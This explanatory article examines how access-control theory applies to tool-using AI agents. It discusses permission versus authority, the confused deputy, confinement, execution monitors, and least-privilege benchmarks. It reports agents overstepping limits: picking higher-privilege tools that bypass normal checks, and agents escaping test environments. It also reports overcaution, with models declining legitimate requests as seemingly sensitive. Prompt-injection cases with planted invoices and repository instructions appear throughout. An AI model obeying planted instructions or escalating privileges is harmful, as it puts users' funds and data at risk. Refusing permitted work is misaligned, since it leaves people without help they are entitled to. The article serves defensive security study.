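# Can what an AI system knows be separated from what it may do? Proposals from capability control and access control

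## What separates what an AI system knows from what it may do?

Capability control and access control are two approaches to limiting the effects an artificial intelligence (AI) system can have. Capability control is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for limiting what an AI system can do, rather than shaping its goals. Access control is an older branch of computer security that governs which people and programs may use which files, services and machines. Both are now relevant to a practical problem with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. These models learn a great deal from their training text and more from what users show them. When companies connect them to mail, code and payment services, the models can work out many things that their operators do not want them to act on.

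An AI office assistant might read a company's mail, write to staff and pay suppliers' invoices of up to $5,000 each. It might know how to empty the company's account but lack permission to do so. It could still cause that loss by persuading a clerk to transfer the money.

### From model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that lets it act through tools over many steps. According to *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the developer specifies which operations exist and what form their inputs take, the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, and code outside the model runs the operation and returns the result. Engineers call the software around the model a harness, which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*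 (2026) defines as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and maintains state.

In the office assistant, the cycle starts when a manager types a request to pay the month's printing bill. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, including one that searches the mail and one that pays invoices. The model returns a call to the search tool. The harness runs the search and adds the invoice to the model's input. The model then returns a call to the payment tool with the payee, amount and reference filled in. The harness submits the order to the payment service under the company's credentials and passes a confirmation or an error back to the model. The cycle ends when the model replies in plain text without calling a tool.

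When a model requests a payment, ordinary software sits between the request and the bank, and a developer can place a check in that software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, takes such requests as its unit of analysis. It includes any request through a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or act on information, so a search of the mail counts as much as a payment. The review treats the model's output as one input to the authorisation decision, which the surrounding system still has to make. Agents often lack that step. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which proposes a gate between model and tools, observes that tool-using agents do not separate proposing an action from authorising it, so a malicious instruction hidden in a document faces no explicit check.

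### Knowledge, ability, permission, authority and authorised scope

| Term | Meaning | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the model can state or infer from its training and from the material in front of it | How bank transfers work; roughly how much the account holds; which clerk handles large payments |
| Ability | What the system can do when nothing stops it | Compose a valid payment order for any sum; write a persuasive message |
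| Permission | An action that the rules enforced on the system directly allow | Read mail; write to staff; pay an invoice of up to $5,000 |
| Authority | All the effects the system can bring about with its permissions, including through other programs and people | Any payment a clerk will make on its word |
| Authorised scope | What the person who delegated the task meant to allow | Pay the printing bill |

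Access rules control which files and services a program can use, but they do little to limit what it can work out. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by the computer scientists Miller and Shapiro, describes access to plain data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program that can work out a number has that number, whether it is 3 or somebody's private key. Similarly, a company can deny a model access to its bank statements, but the model may still work out the balance if it reads enough invoices and receipts.

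Eide and Holt (2026) treat ability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. Their paper, *ARC*, is a proposal for governing robots from a company that promotes its own certification scheme. In their example, a care-home resident tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." Giving medication is outside the robot's authorised scope, even if it is physically able to do so, so it should decline, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange. The same robot may have a permission in a warehouse that it lacks in a care home, with no change in its hardware or training.

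The distinction between permission and authority is less familiar, and the invoice example depends on it. Miller and Shapiro define permissions as what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and authority as the effects it may cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob does not. If Alice may talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without either of them breaking a rule.

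Specialists still have to defend the distinction. When Nicol (*Permity*, 2026) suggested on a security mailing list that one new word could cover both ideas, Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but anyone who requests the page sees the file's contents. Someone who analyzed only permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

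The office assistant is in Bob's position. Its payment tool rejects anything above $5,000, but the clerk's does not. If the assistant may write to the clerk, and the clerk acts on its messages, the assistant's authority extends to the whole account. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* relays a similar scenario from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. A finance assistant reads a fraudulent supplier invoice and recommends an urgent payment, and a person performs the final step, which is the one recorded in the audit trail.

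How far authority reaches is hard to establish. The arrangement of permissions alone gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe", as Miller and Shapiro put it. The assistant can reach the clerk and the clerk can reach the account, so the answer for the full balance is "maybe". A tighter bound has to take behaviour into account, for instance that the clerk telephones the supplier before every large payment. Such a bound lasts only as long as the behaviour does, because, as Karp pointed out in the same exchange, authority changes when whatever is at the other end changes its behaviour, even though permission stays the same. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of both terms for a small model programming language. No comparable formal account exists of an accounts clerk's behaviour, and for an agent that writes to people the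 cautious "maybe" may be the best answer available.

Authorised scope raises a different difficulty because it begins as a person's intention. Suppose the mail also contains a $3,000 invoice that the company disputes. The assistant has permission to pay it, but the manager who asked about the printing bill did not intend that. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes systems that are "working as designed" while taking steps a person would be unlikely to approve. Surapani and colleagues attribute this gap between permission and intention to how people delegate. An instruction such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, and software cannot check an action against a goal. It can check permissions, such as a general right to read files, but these do not specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents, the allowed recipients or when the task ends.

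Computer security's long-standing answer is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the rule means the least permission or the least authority, and they call the difference enormous. An assistant with a $5,000 cap has little permission but a lot of authority if a clerk will do whatever it asks.

### Where a separation can be built

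Developers and operators can separate what an AI system knows from what it may do by limiting what the model knows, who may query it, what its tools accept, or what its environment allows.

A developer can limit what a model knows by leaving chosen material out of the training data (data filtering) or by altering the trained model so that it no longer shows that material (unlearning). Under vetted access, a provider opens the model, or a less restricted form of it, only to approved users. A check on tool calls can refuse any request that breaks a rule, as the payment tool does for payments above $5,000. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, machines and networks the agent's code can reach.

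These places suit different dangers. Removing knowledge makes sense for subjects that few users need, but it suits the office assistant badly because bookkeeping requires the same understanding of invoices and transfers as fraud. The company would do better to open the assistant only to finance staff, have the payment tool accept only known suppliers, and connect the agent only to the mail server and the payment service. These measures would not stop the message to the clerk. To address that, the company would have to restrict whom the assistant may write to, or what a clerk may do based on what it says.

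Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* similarly divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through weaknesses in the other three. In an engineering article, Anthropic also separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. The company says that safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with an agent's ability and access. It now routinely grants agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. Limits on tools and environment directly address the possible damage, and an operator can set them without first predicting how the model will behave.

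Sancho (2026) reached a similar position in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments that year. He argues that controlling what a model knows is only part of the problem, and that organisations must also control what it can reach. Sancho works for a security vendor, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between what a model knows and what it can reach does not depend on that interest.

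### Who pushes against the limit

A limit that works in ordinary use may fail when someone, or the system itself, tries to get past it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes agent risk to misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks that arrive through files, tools or network content. An outside attacker with no access to the agent can use prompt injection, placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A user who has access may ask for more than the rules allow. The system can also push against a limit without malice while pursuing its task. Surapani and colleagues assume only that language models are unreliable judges of what they may do. They also count an insider who gives an agent overly broad credentials as a possible adversary.

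The same limit can perform very differently against each of these. Vetted access keeps a stranger from querying the office assistant, but the stranger can still send the company an invoice that an approved employee's assistant will read. A payment tool that accepts only listed suppliers stops a false invoice from an unknown sender and a model that has misread a genuine one, but not an employee whose job includes editing the list. Data filtering reduces what every user can draw from a model, but it does not stop an agent from misusing harmless knowledge, such as how to pay a bill. A report that a safeguard worked is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these it worked against.

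### Why an instruction is not a permission

The easiest limit to set is a sentence in the prompt, such as "You are a bookkeeping assistant; never pay more than $5,000." *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) explains how this differs from a cap in the payment tool by separating an agent's technical capability, assigned role and operational authority. Technical capability is the set of actions the agent can produce given its model, tools, credentials and environment. The assigned role is the function its instructions give it. Operational authority is what policy and current evidence justify letting it do. This is closer to what Miller and Shapiro call permission than to what they call authority.

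Shajari requires that the authority in force at any time t, A<sub>eff</sub>(t), be no more permissive in any respect than A, the ceiling that the delegating party declares. In simplified notation, this is A<sub>eff</sub>(t) ⪯ A. Neither the agent's capability nor its role can raise the ceiling or the authority in force. A general-purpose model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to compose a trade and request its execution. The instructions influence what the agent proposes, but the boundary exists only where something outside the model checks the proposal. That check can take the role into account only if the governing system represents and enforces it.

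A request can fall within an enforced standing permission and still not go ahead. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but an $8,000 order is put on hold because it lacks a required compliance clearance. His prototype covers only trading, with a simulated broker, so the case for the threefold distinction depends more on his argument than on his tests.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written information about permissions helps models refuse unauthorised requests. It uses 135 pairs of office scenarios, with the same request authorised in one scenario and unauthorised in the other. The two scenarios differ only in one fact supplied by the harness, such as the user's permissions or whether a verified colleague wrote a memo. The team tested ten models in April and May 2026. When the prompt contained no such information,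 as in the four agent programs the team audited, the models refused 40% of unauthorised requests. When the prompt named the source of each document, listed the permitted actions and told the models to respect both, they refused 86% on average. In that condition, four models refused at least 98%, while Grok 4.20 refused 32%.

Clear information in the prompt is useful, but it is still text, and other text can contradict it. When the researchers planted false statements of source or permission in documents, models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), which trains models to reason about permissions before they answer, starts from the premise that permission labels in the input are not enough on their own. According to *AGENTCAP*, training is also limited, because the decision stays probabilistic and is made inside the process that the attacker is trying to influence.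 Newer models may refuse more reliably than those of spring 2026, but they could still fail to refuse, whereas the cap in the payment tool applies whatever the model decides.

A check outside the model blocks every call that breaks its rule, as long as every call passes through it. Siu and colleagues calculated that an ideal check would, by design, raise refusals of unauthorised requests to 100%. But the share of pairs in which both the legitimate and the unauthorised request were handled correctly would rise only from 49% to 63%. The models left more than a third of the legitimate requests undone, and a check cannot make a model carry out a request. In about a fifth of the failures the team examined, the model had declined because the material seemed sensitive.

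The check also needs the right facts. The software can consult a list to see whether a user may pay invoices. But if the request came from a document, no such list gives the answer, so the software needs a record of which text led to the call.

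## What had computer security already worked out?

Computer security had to trace requests to their source long before anyone connected a language model to a payment service. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a system cannot check every access properly without a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from. They also set out principles for designing such checks, and other researchers, then and later, worked out what the checks can achieve. These results concern programs that share a computer and apply whether or not one of those programs contains a language model.

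### Principles for limiting access

Nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious. Four of them are directly relevant to AI agents: least privilege, complete mediation, fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege.

Least privilege limits each program and user to the permissions their task needs. Its main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because only the programs that hold a permission could have misused it. If the payment tool is the only program with the company's bank credentials, an auditor looking into a missing payment can start there. The rule assumes that someone knows what the task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that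 for an AI agent, nobody knows this until the user has stated the task.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of shortcuts that store the result of an earlier check. If a stored result allows an employee to approve invoices and the employee then changes jobs, the result is wrong until someone updates it.

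Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access unless a rule grants it. The argument for this is that mistakes in the rules are more likely to be noticed. Suppose the company keeps a list of approved suppliers and forgets a genuine one. The payment tool rejects the invoice, the supplier complains and someone corrects the list. If the company instead keeps a list of banned suppliers and forgets a fraudulent one, the payment goes through and perhaps nobody notices.

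Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes. If different people or programs keep the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The office assistant's large payments, which the assistant requests and a clerk makes, meet this standard only if the clerk checks each request independently. If the clerk relies on the assistant's word, one false invoice could deceive both.

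The other principles are to keep protection mechanisms small, avoid relying on a secret design, share few mechanisms between users, and make the controls easy to use. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of any of the eight as a warning that the design deserves a closer look. They doubted that records of a breach could often replace prevention. A forced filing cabinet shows the damage, but a clever intruder in a computer can undo the damage and alter the record. They dealt mostly with direct access and set aside indirect access, such as asking a database for the average of figures one may not read.

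### The access matrix and the leak question

To reason about where permissions can spread, researchers write them in a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives an example in which Sam creates two files and lets Joe run one and read the other.

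| Subject | Code (a file) | Data (a file) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix changes when a subject issues a command. The command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, when Sam lets Joe read Data, the command checks that Sam owns Data, then adds "read" to Joe's cell for Data.

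Before Sam grants a right, he may want to know whether it could spread further. In the model, a right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. Many leaks are harmless, including Sam's own grant to Joe, so Sam would remove himself from the matrix, along with anyone else he trusts not to pass the right on. He would then ask whether any sequence of commands by the remaining subjects could leak the right. Harrison and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

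Their proof builds a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape is represented by a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. If the machine is at that cell, another right records the machine's internal state. Each command carries out one move by deleting some rights and adding others. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide for every protection system whether a right will leak. A similar reduction appears in some later arguments that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligent system.

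Under a stronger form of the theorem, there is a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix, so writing a separate checking program for each system is not enough.

Some restricted systems escape the theorem, though often at a price:

- **Systems in which each command performs only one operation.** An algorithm exists, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Creating a file in their own example already takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner.
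- **Systems that cannot create new subjects or objects.** The question becomes decidable, but it belongs to a class of problems that probably take exponential time. Real computers have finite storage, which makes the question decidable in principle and still hard to answer.
- **Particular systems with simple rules.** Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the 1976 paper to mean that nobody can ever decide the question, and they cite at least three protection systems for which researchers have shown the opposite.

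The question remains undecidable even when subjects can add rights but not remove them, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the original paper, neither of which overturned its main theorem. The argument about one-operation commands wrongly ignored steps that delete rights, and Tripunitara and Li supplied a corrected proof. The other error concerned questions about a particular object. They proved that these questions are undecidable too, and so is whether a given program can ever obtain a given right to a given file, which is the question an operator would most often ask.

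They also give a small system that can be checked by hand. Alice owns a file, and nobody holds the right to read it. The only command that grants the read right requires the person granting it to hold it already, so no sequence of commands can give anyone that right.

The theorem thus shows that no checker can work for every set of permission rules, but designers can still choose rules simple enough to analyse. The question hardly arises for an office assistant whose tools cannot change anybody's permissions, and so cannot alter the matrix, though the assistant can still do harm with the rights already granted.

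### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described how a program did that kind of harm at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He called the story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff later modified the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and store them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

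The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

None of the obvious repairs worked. If the compiler refused to write in other directories, it would block users with good reason to send output there. The programmers could not have added a check for SYSX, because the name did not exist when they wrote the output code. A check for the billing file alone would have left the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. The output code had been correct when it was written, and it became dangerous only when the compiler received an extra permission for a different purpose.

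Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of permission. The compiler should have used the user's permissions to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but the request to open a file did not record which applied. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. The change also did not cover resources other than files, which had their own permission schemes.

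The case shows that checking a program's permissions is not enough when somebody else has shaped the request. The operating system checked the access, as complete mediation requires, and approved it. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the same fault, in which the system acts on an outsider's text with the user's permissions.

### Access lists and capability tokens

Hardy's remedy depends on how a system stores the access matrix. If the system stores it by column, each object has an access list of the subjects that may use it. When a program asks for a file, the system looks up who is asking. If the system stores the matrix by row, each subject holds capability tokens, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and grant use of it. Security texts call such a token a "capability", a word AI researchers use for ability.

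With tokens, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The compiler would have to use the matching token to write to either file. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a token for it, and knowing the file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write to it.

Unix offers both styles, as Miller and Shapiro show with two ways of copying a file. In the command `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives the copying program two names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to read and write any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the program two open connections. Those connections are all the program needs, although in practice Unix also leaves it with the rest of the user's permissions.

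A pure capability system would remove those remaining permissions. A program could then use an existing resource only if it started with a token for it or received one from another program. Two groups of programs with no tokens connecting them could never become connected. An analyst could work out how far access might spread by following the tokens that connect programs. The undecidability theorem does not rule out tractable rules of this kind.

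Some formal analyses concluded that capability systems could not take back access or confine a program. Miller and Shapiro reply that those analyses covered only who held which token, not what the programs did. For example, to give Bob temporary use of a file, Alice can give him a token for a small program that forwards his requests to the file until his time is up.

Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on capability tokens, so he had an interest in recommending them. He conceded that systems which added tokens to older mechanisms sometimes ended up with the disadvantages of both. His remedy works only if the program uses the right token for each purpose. An agent that holds tokens for all of a user's files and chooses among them based on text it has read could still choose the wrong one.

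### Permission and authority at different levels

While Alice's forwarding program is running, Bob has authority over the file but not permission to open it. Miller and Shapiro adapted this distinction from Bishop and Snyder, who separated transfers of formal rights from transfers of actual access. Miller defined "permission" and "authority" informally in his dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), which is about letting separately written programs cooperate without damaging one another.

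The line between permission and authority depends on which layer of a system one examines. The bank may accept payments of any size made with the company's credentials, while the payment tool that holds those credentials refuses anything above $5,000. Seen from the bank, the tool has permission to pay any sum, and only the tool's behaviour limits the assistant's authority to payments of $5,000 or less. Seen from the assistant, the cap is a fixed limit on its permission. The assistant can bring about the same effects under both descriptions. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, permission, unlike authority, is relative to a frame of reference.

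This distinction affects proofs as well as terminology. Miller and Shapiro say that for thirty years the formal literature treated every program as hostile. An analysis that does this cannot account for programs designed to limit others, such as the forwarding program or the payment tool. Drossopoulou and colleagues proposed formal definitions that include bounds that take such behaviour into account. A short list of permissions therefore does not show that a system is harmless, but designers can still limit authority with small programs that they can inspect closely.

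### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data that the program needs to do its work. The customer has evidence if the program gives wrong answers, but will probably never find out if it sends the data to its owner. The confinement problem is to let the program use the data while preventing it from passing the data to anyone except the customer. The problem does not include limiting what the program can work out from the data.

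Lampson grouped the possible leaks by the route they take:

- **Storage channels** are places that the service can write to and an outsider can read, such as a file in the owner's directory.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service has good reason to send to others, such as the bill, which its owner also sees.
- **Covert channels** are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load that the service puts on the machine, which another program can measure. Later writers often count storage channels as covert too.

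A service cannot leak data if it keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. Requiring this is impractical, because it forbids even routine requests to the operating system. Lampson proposed a weaker rule that lets a confined program call other programs if they are trusted or also confined. The operating system must then be trustworthy, meaning that it blocks or controls every channel through which data could leak.

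Lampson suggested that the customer calculate the bill from published prices, so that the service could only accept or refuse the job. The operating system could counter covert channels by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity, so that the load others observe matches what the customer specified.

It is hard to find all the channels and to close them without losing too much performance. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably.

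A promise that nothing will leak is therefore hard to justify on a shared machine. Lampson's less demanding option was to limit how much information a channel can carry. A suitably restricted bill might carry a few bits, or tens of bits. Whether that is acceptable depends on the secret. Tens of bits are a negligible part of a mailbox, but a four-digit PIN takes only about 13. The office assistant's payments are a legitimate channel of this kind, since suppliers see the amount and the reference. A reference field that accepts only an invoice number can carry much less information than one that accepts free text.

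### What a monitor can enforce

The payment tool's cap is an example of execution monitoring, in which a mechanism watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system access checks work this way. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor sees only the steps the program takes, not what it will do next or would have done with different input.

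Schneider showed that an enforceable rule must meet three conditions. It must judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs. If a partial run breaks the rule, no later step can repair the violation, because the program might stop before taking that step. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Let OK(σ) mean that a run σ obeys the rule, let τσ be a finite run τ followed by σ, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of σ. The second and third conditions are then:

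- If OK(τ) is false, then OK(τσ) is false for every σ.
- If OK(σ) is false, then OK(σ[..i]) is false for some i.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. Each states that some particular bad thing never happens, such as a single payment exceeding $5,000. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs to track only whether the program has read a file. It lets messages through until the program reads one, then stops the program the first time it tries to send a message.

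"Every supplier is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because however long a supplier has waited, the payment could still come. A monitor can stop bad payments, but it cannot guarantee that suppliers will be paid.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds, because it can halt a program but can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later dealt with such cases by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and gave exact conditions for when a rule is enforceable.

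Rules on information flow fail Schneider's first condition. Suppose a program reads a secret bit and prints a bit. There are four possible runs, since each bit can be 0 or 1. If all four are equally likely, the printed bit reveals nothing about the secret. A second program always prints the secret, so its only possible runs are secret 0 with output 0 and secret 1 with output 1. Both runs can also occur in the first program. A monitor that judges each run separately and allows the first program must therefore accept both, so it can't stop the second.

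Schneider's theorem does not cover methods that examine a program's code before it runs, because these can compare possible runs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that such methods are harder to apply to an agent, which has no fixed program to analyse.

A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule that prevents the unwanted flow along with some harmless behaviour. The ban on messages after reading a file is such a rule, provided messages are the only way out. It works only if the monitor recognises every way to read a file or send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. The ban would keep the office assistant from passing on anything in a file by message, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a customer once it had opened a price list. Information-flow control tries to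 make such rules less strict by labelling data according to source or secrecy and restricting only where the labelled data may go.

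## Can an agent be held to the permissions its task needs?

A blanket rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file, can be applied without knowing what the program is for. Least privilege depends on the task, so someone has to work out an agent's permissions again for each request.

### Why a task's needs are hard to state

The developer of an ordinary program can list its permissions before anyone runs it. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that an agent's list depends on what the user has just asked for in ordinary language and on how the agent carries out the request.

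The steps may also be unknown when the work starts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. But the list asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the messaging service Slack. The agent now needs to read more mail and post a message, which nobody could have known from the request. A malicious instruction in another email would also reach the agent as text that seems to call for new permissions.

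Even when the steps are known, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the printer's invoice is both in the company's mailbox and in a shared folder. Permission to read either would be enough, but neither permission includes the other. MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, orders permissions by which ones include others. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that MiniScope settles the remaining choices by assigning numerical weights and computing the set with the lowest total, and that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether that set is unique. Whoever assigns the weights therefore helps decide which set counts as the smallest.

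Many operators avoid these difficulties by granting too many permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which hosts software projects, had more permissions than they needed. The paper's main example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can change data, in every repository (project folder) its user can access.

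The user in the example has 50 repositories. To summarize the open issues in one of them, the agent needs two read-only tools in that repository. If every tool worked in every repository, the token would allow about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, 800 of them with write access. If the task also included labelling an issue, the agent would need permission to make one kind of change in one repository.

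Excess permissions matter because attackers can use them. Parkinson and his co-authors cite a report that an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing program, which requires write permission, and the one after that might involve another repository.

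### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents has to apply at five levels. The table shows what each level could mean when a manager asks the office assistant to pay the month's printing bill.

| Level | What it limits | For the printing bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Which tools the model can see | The mail search and the payment tool, but not a tool that edits the supplier list |
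| Single calls | Whether the current step needs the chosen tool | No payment before the assistant has found the invoice |
| Arguments | The recipient, file, amount or other details of a call | The printer's account and the sum due |
| Data returned | How much of a tool's output reaches the model | The printer's invoice, with unrelated mail left out |
| Delegation | What the agent can pass to a sub-agent, another agent that does part of the task | Permission to find the invoice but not to pay it |

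An agent cannot misuse a tool it cannot call. An agent that summarises an email, for example, does not need tools for sending or deleting mail. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose software that hides such tools until the task requires them and a trusted source has authorised their use. In their tests, which included seven commercially hosted models, planted instructions could not trigger the hidden high-risk tools. The protection failed when the planted text could forge the authorisation. It also does not prevent misuse of a tool after a legitimate authorisation.

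*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software frameworks for building agents and found that they limited which tools an agent had but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised. With those defaults, an AI office assistant with a payment tool could pay anyone.

Checks on arguments can also miss the purpose of a call. Surapani and colleagues note that an email may have a valid address and an acceptable length while its text contains customer data from a different task. Limiting the data that tools return makes this less likely. It also helps because an operator can withdraw a permission but cannot easily remove data the model has already received.

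Delegation can undo limits at the other levels. When an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, it may summarise the instructions and leave out a restriction. In one of the review's examples, a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices, and the agent passes the work to a finance sub-agent without saying that the permission is read-only. If the sub-agent then follows planted instructions to make a payment, the bank receives valid credentials and cannot tell that the user never authorised the payment.

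The usual remedy is to let permissions shrink, but never grow, as they pass from one agent to another. In *AGENTCAP*, an agent can pass on a token only if five conditions hold. Let a be the permitted action, r the resource, b the number of calls left, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. With a prime marking the sub-agent's token, the conditions are:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

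The last condition guarantees that every chain of delegation ends. In the team's tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session. But because the action and resource must stay the same, an agent with a token for a whole mailbox cannot pass on a token for one folder. To do that, it would have to hold a token for that folder itself.

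*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a different arrangement for coding agents. Before the agent reads any project files or tool results, a model predicts which permissions the whole task will need. The software turns that prediction into a fixed limit, and every sub-agent's permissions must fall within it. Text that the agent reads later cannot raise the limit.

### What agents choose when several tools would do

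Tight limits would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven models do this. They built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare and databases. Each scenario has a task and six tools that can each complete it, three with lower privileges and three with higher. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three bypass that system, for instance by writing directly to the employee database.

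Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the lower-privilege tools were good enough. During a run, these tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. The researchers recorded an over-privileged choice whenever the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all the lower-privilege ones.

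Six of the eleven models made such a choice in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 used a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In one small model, such training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. The study used simulated tools that were interchangeable, which real tools often are not. The results show a tendency in these models and do not measure how often deployed agents cause harm.

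One possible explanation is that the models did not know which tools were more powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut the rate of over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of this improvement was only a delay, because the model tried each lower-privilege tool once and then turned to a more powerful one, although retrying any of the weaker tools would have worked.

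The labels helped more when the team also told the model to prefer minimal permissions and to retry before escalating. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the scenarios without a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8% with neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but without the labels or the extra instruction it completed only about a fifth of the tasks, mostly because it stopped and reported the errors.

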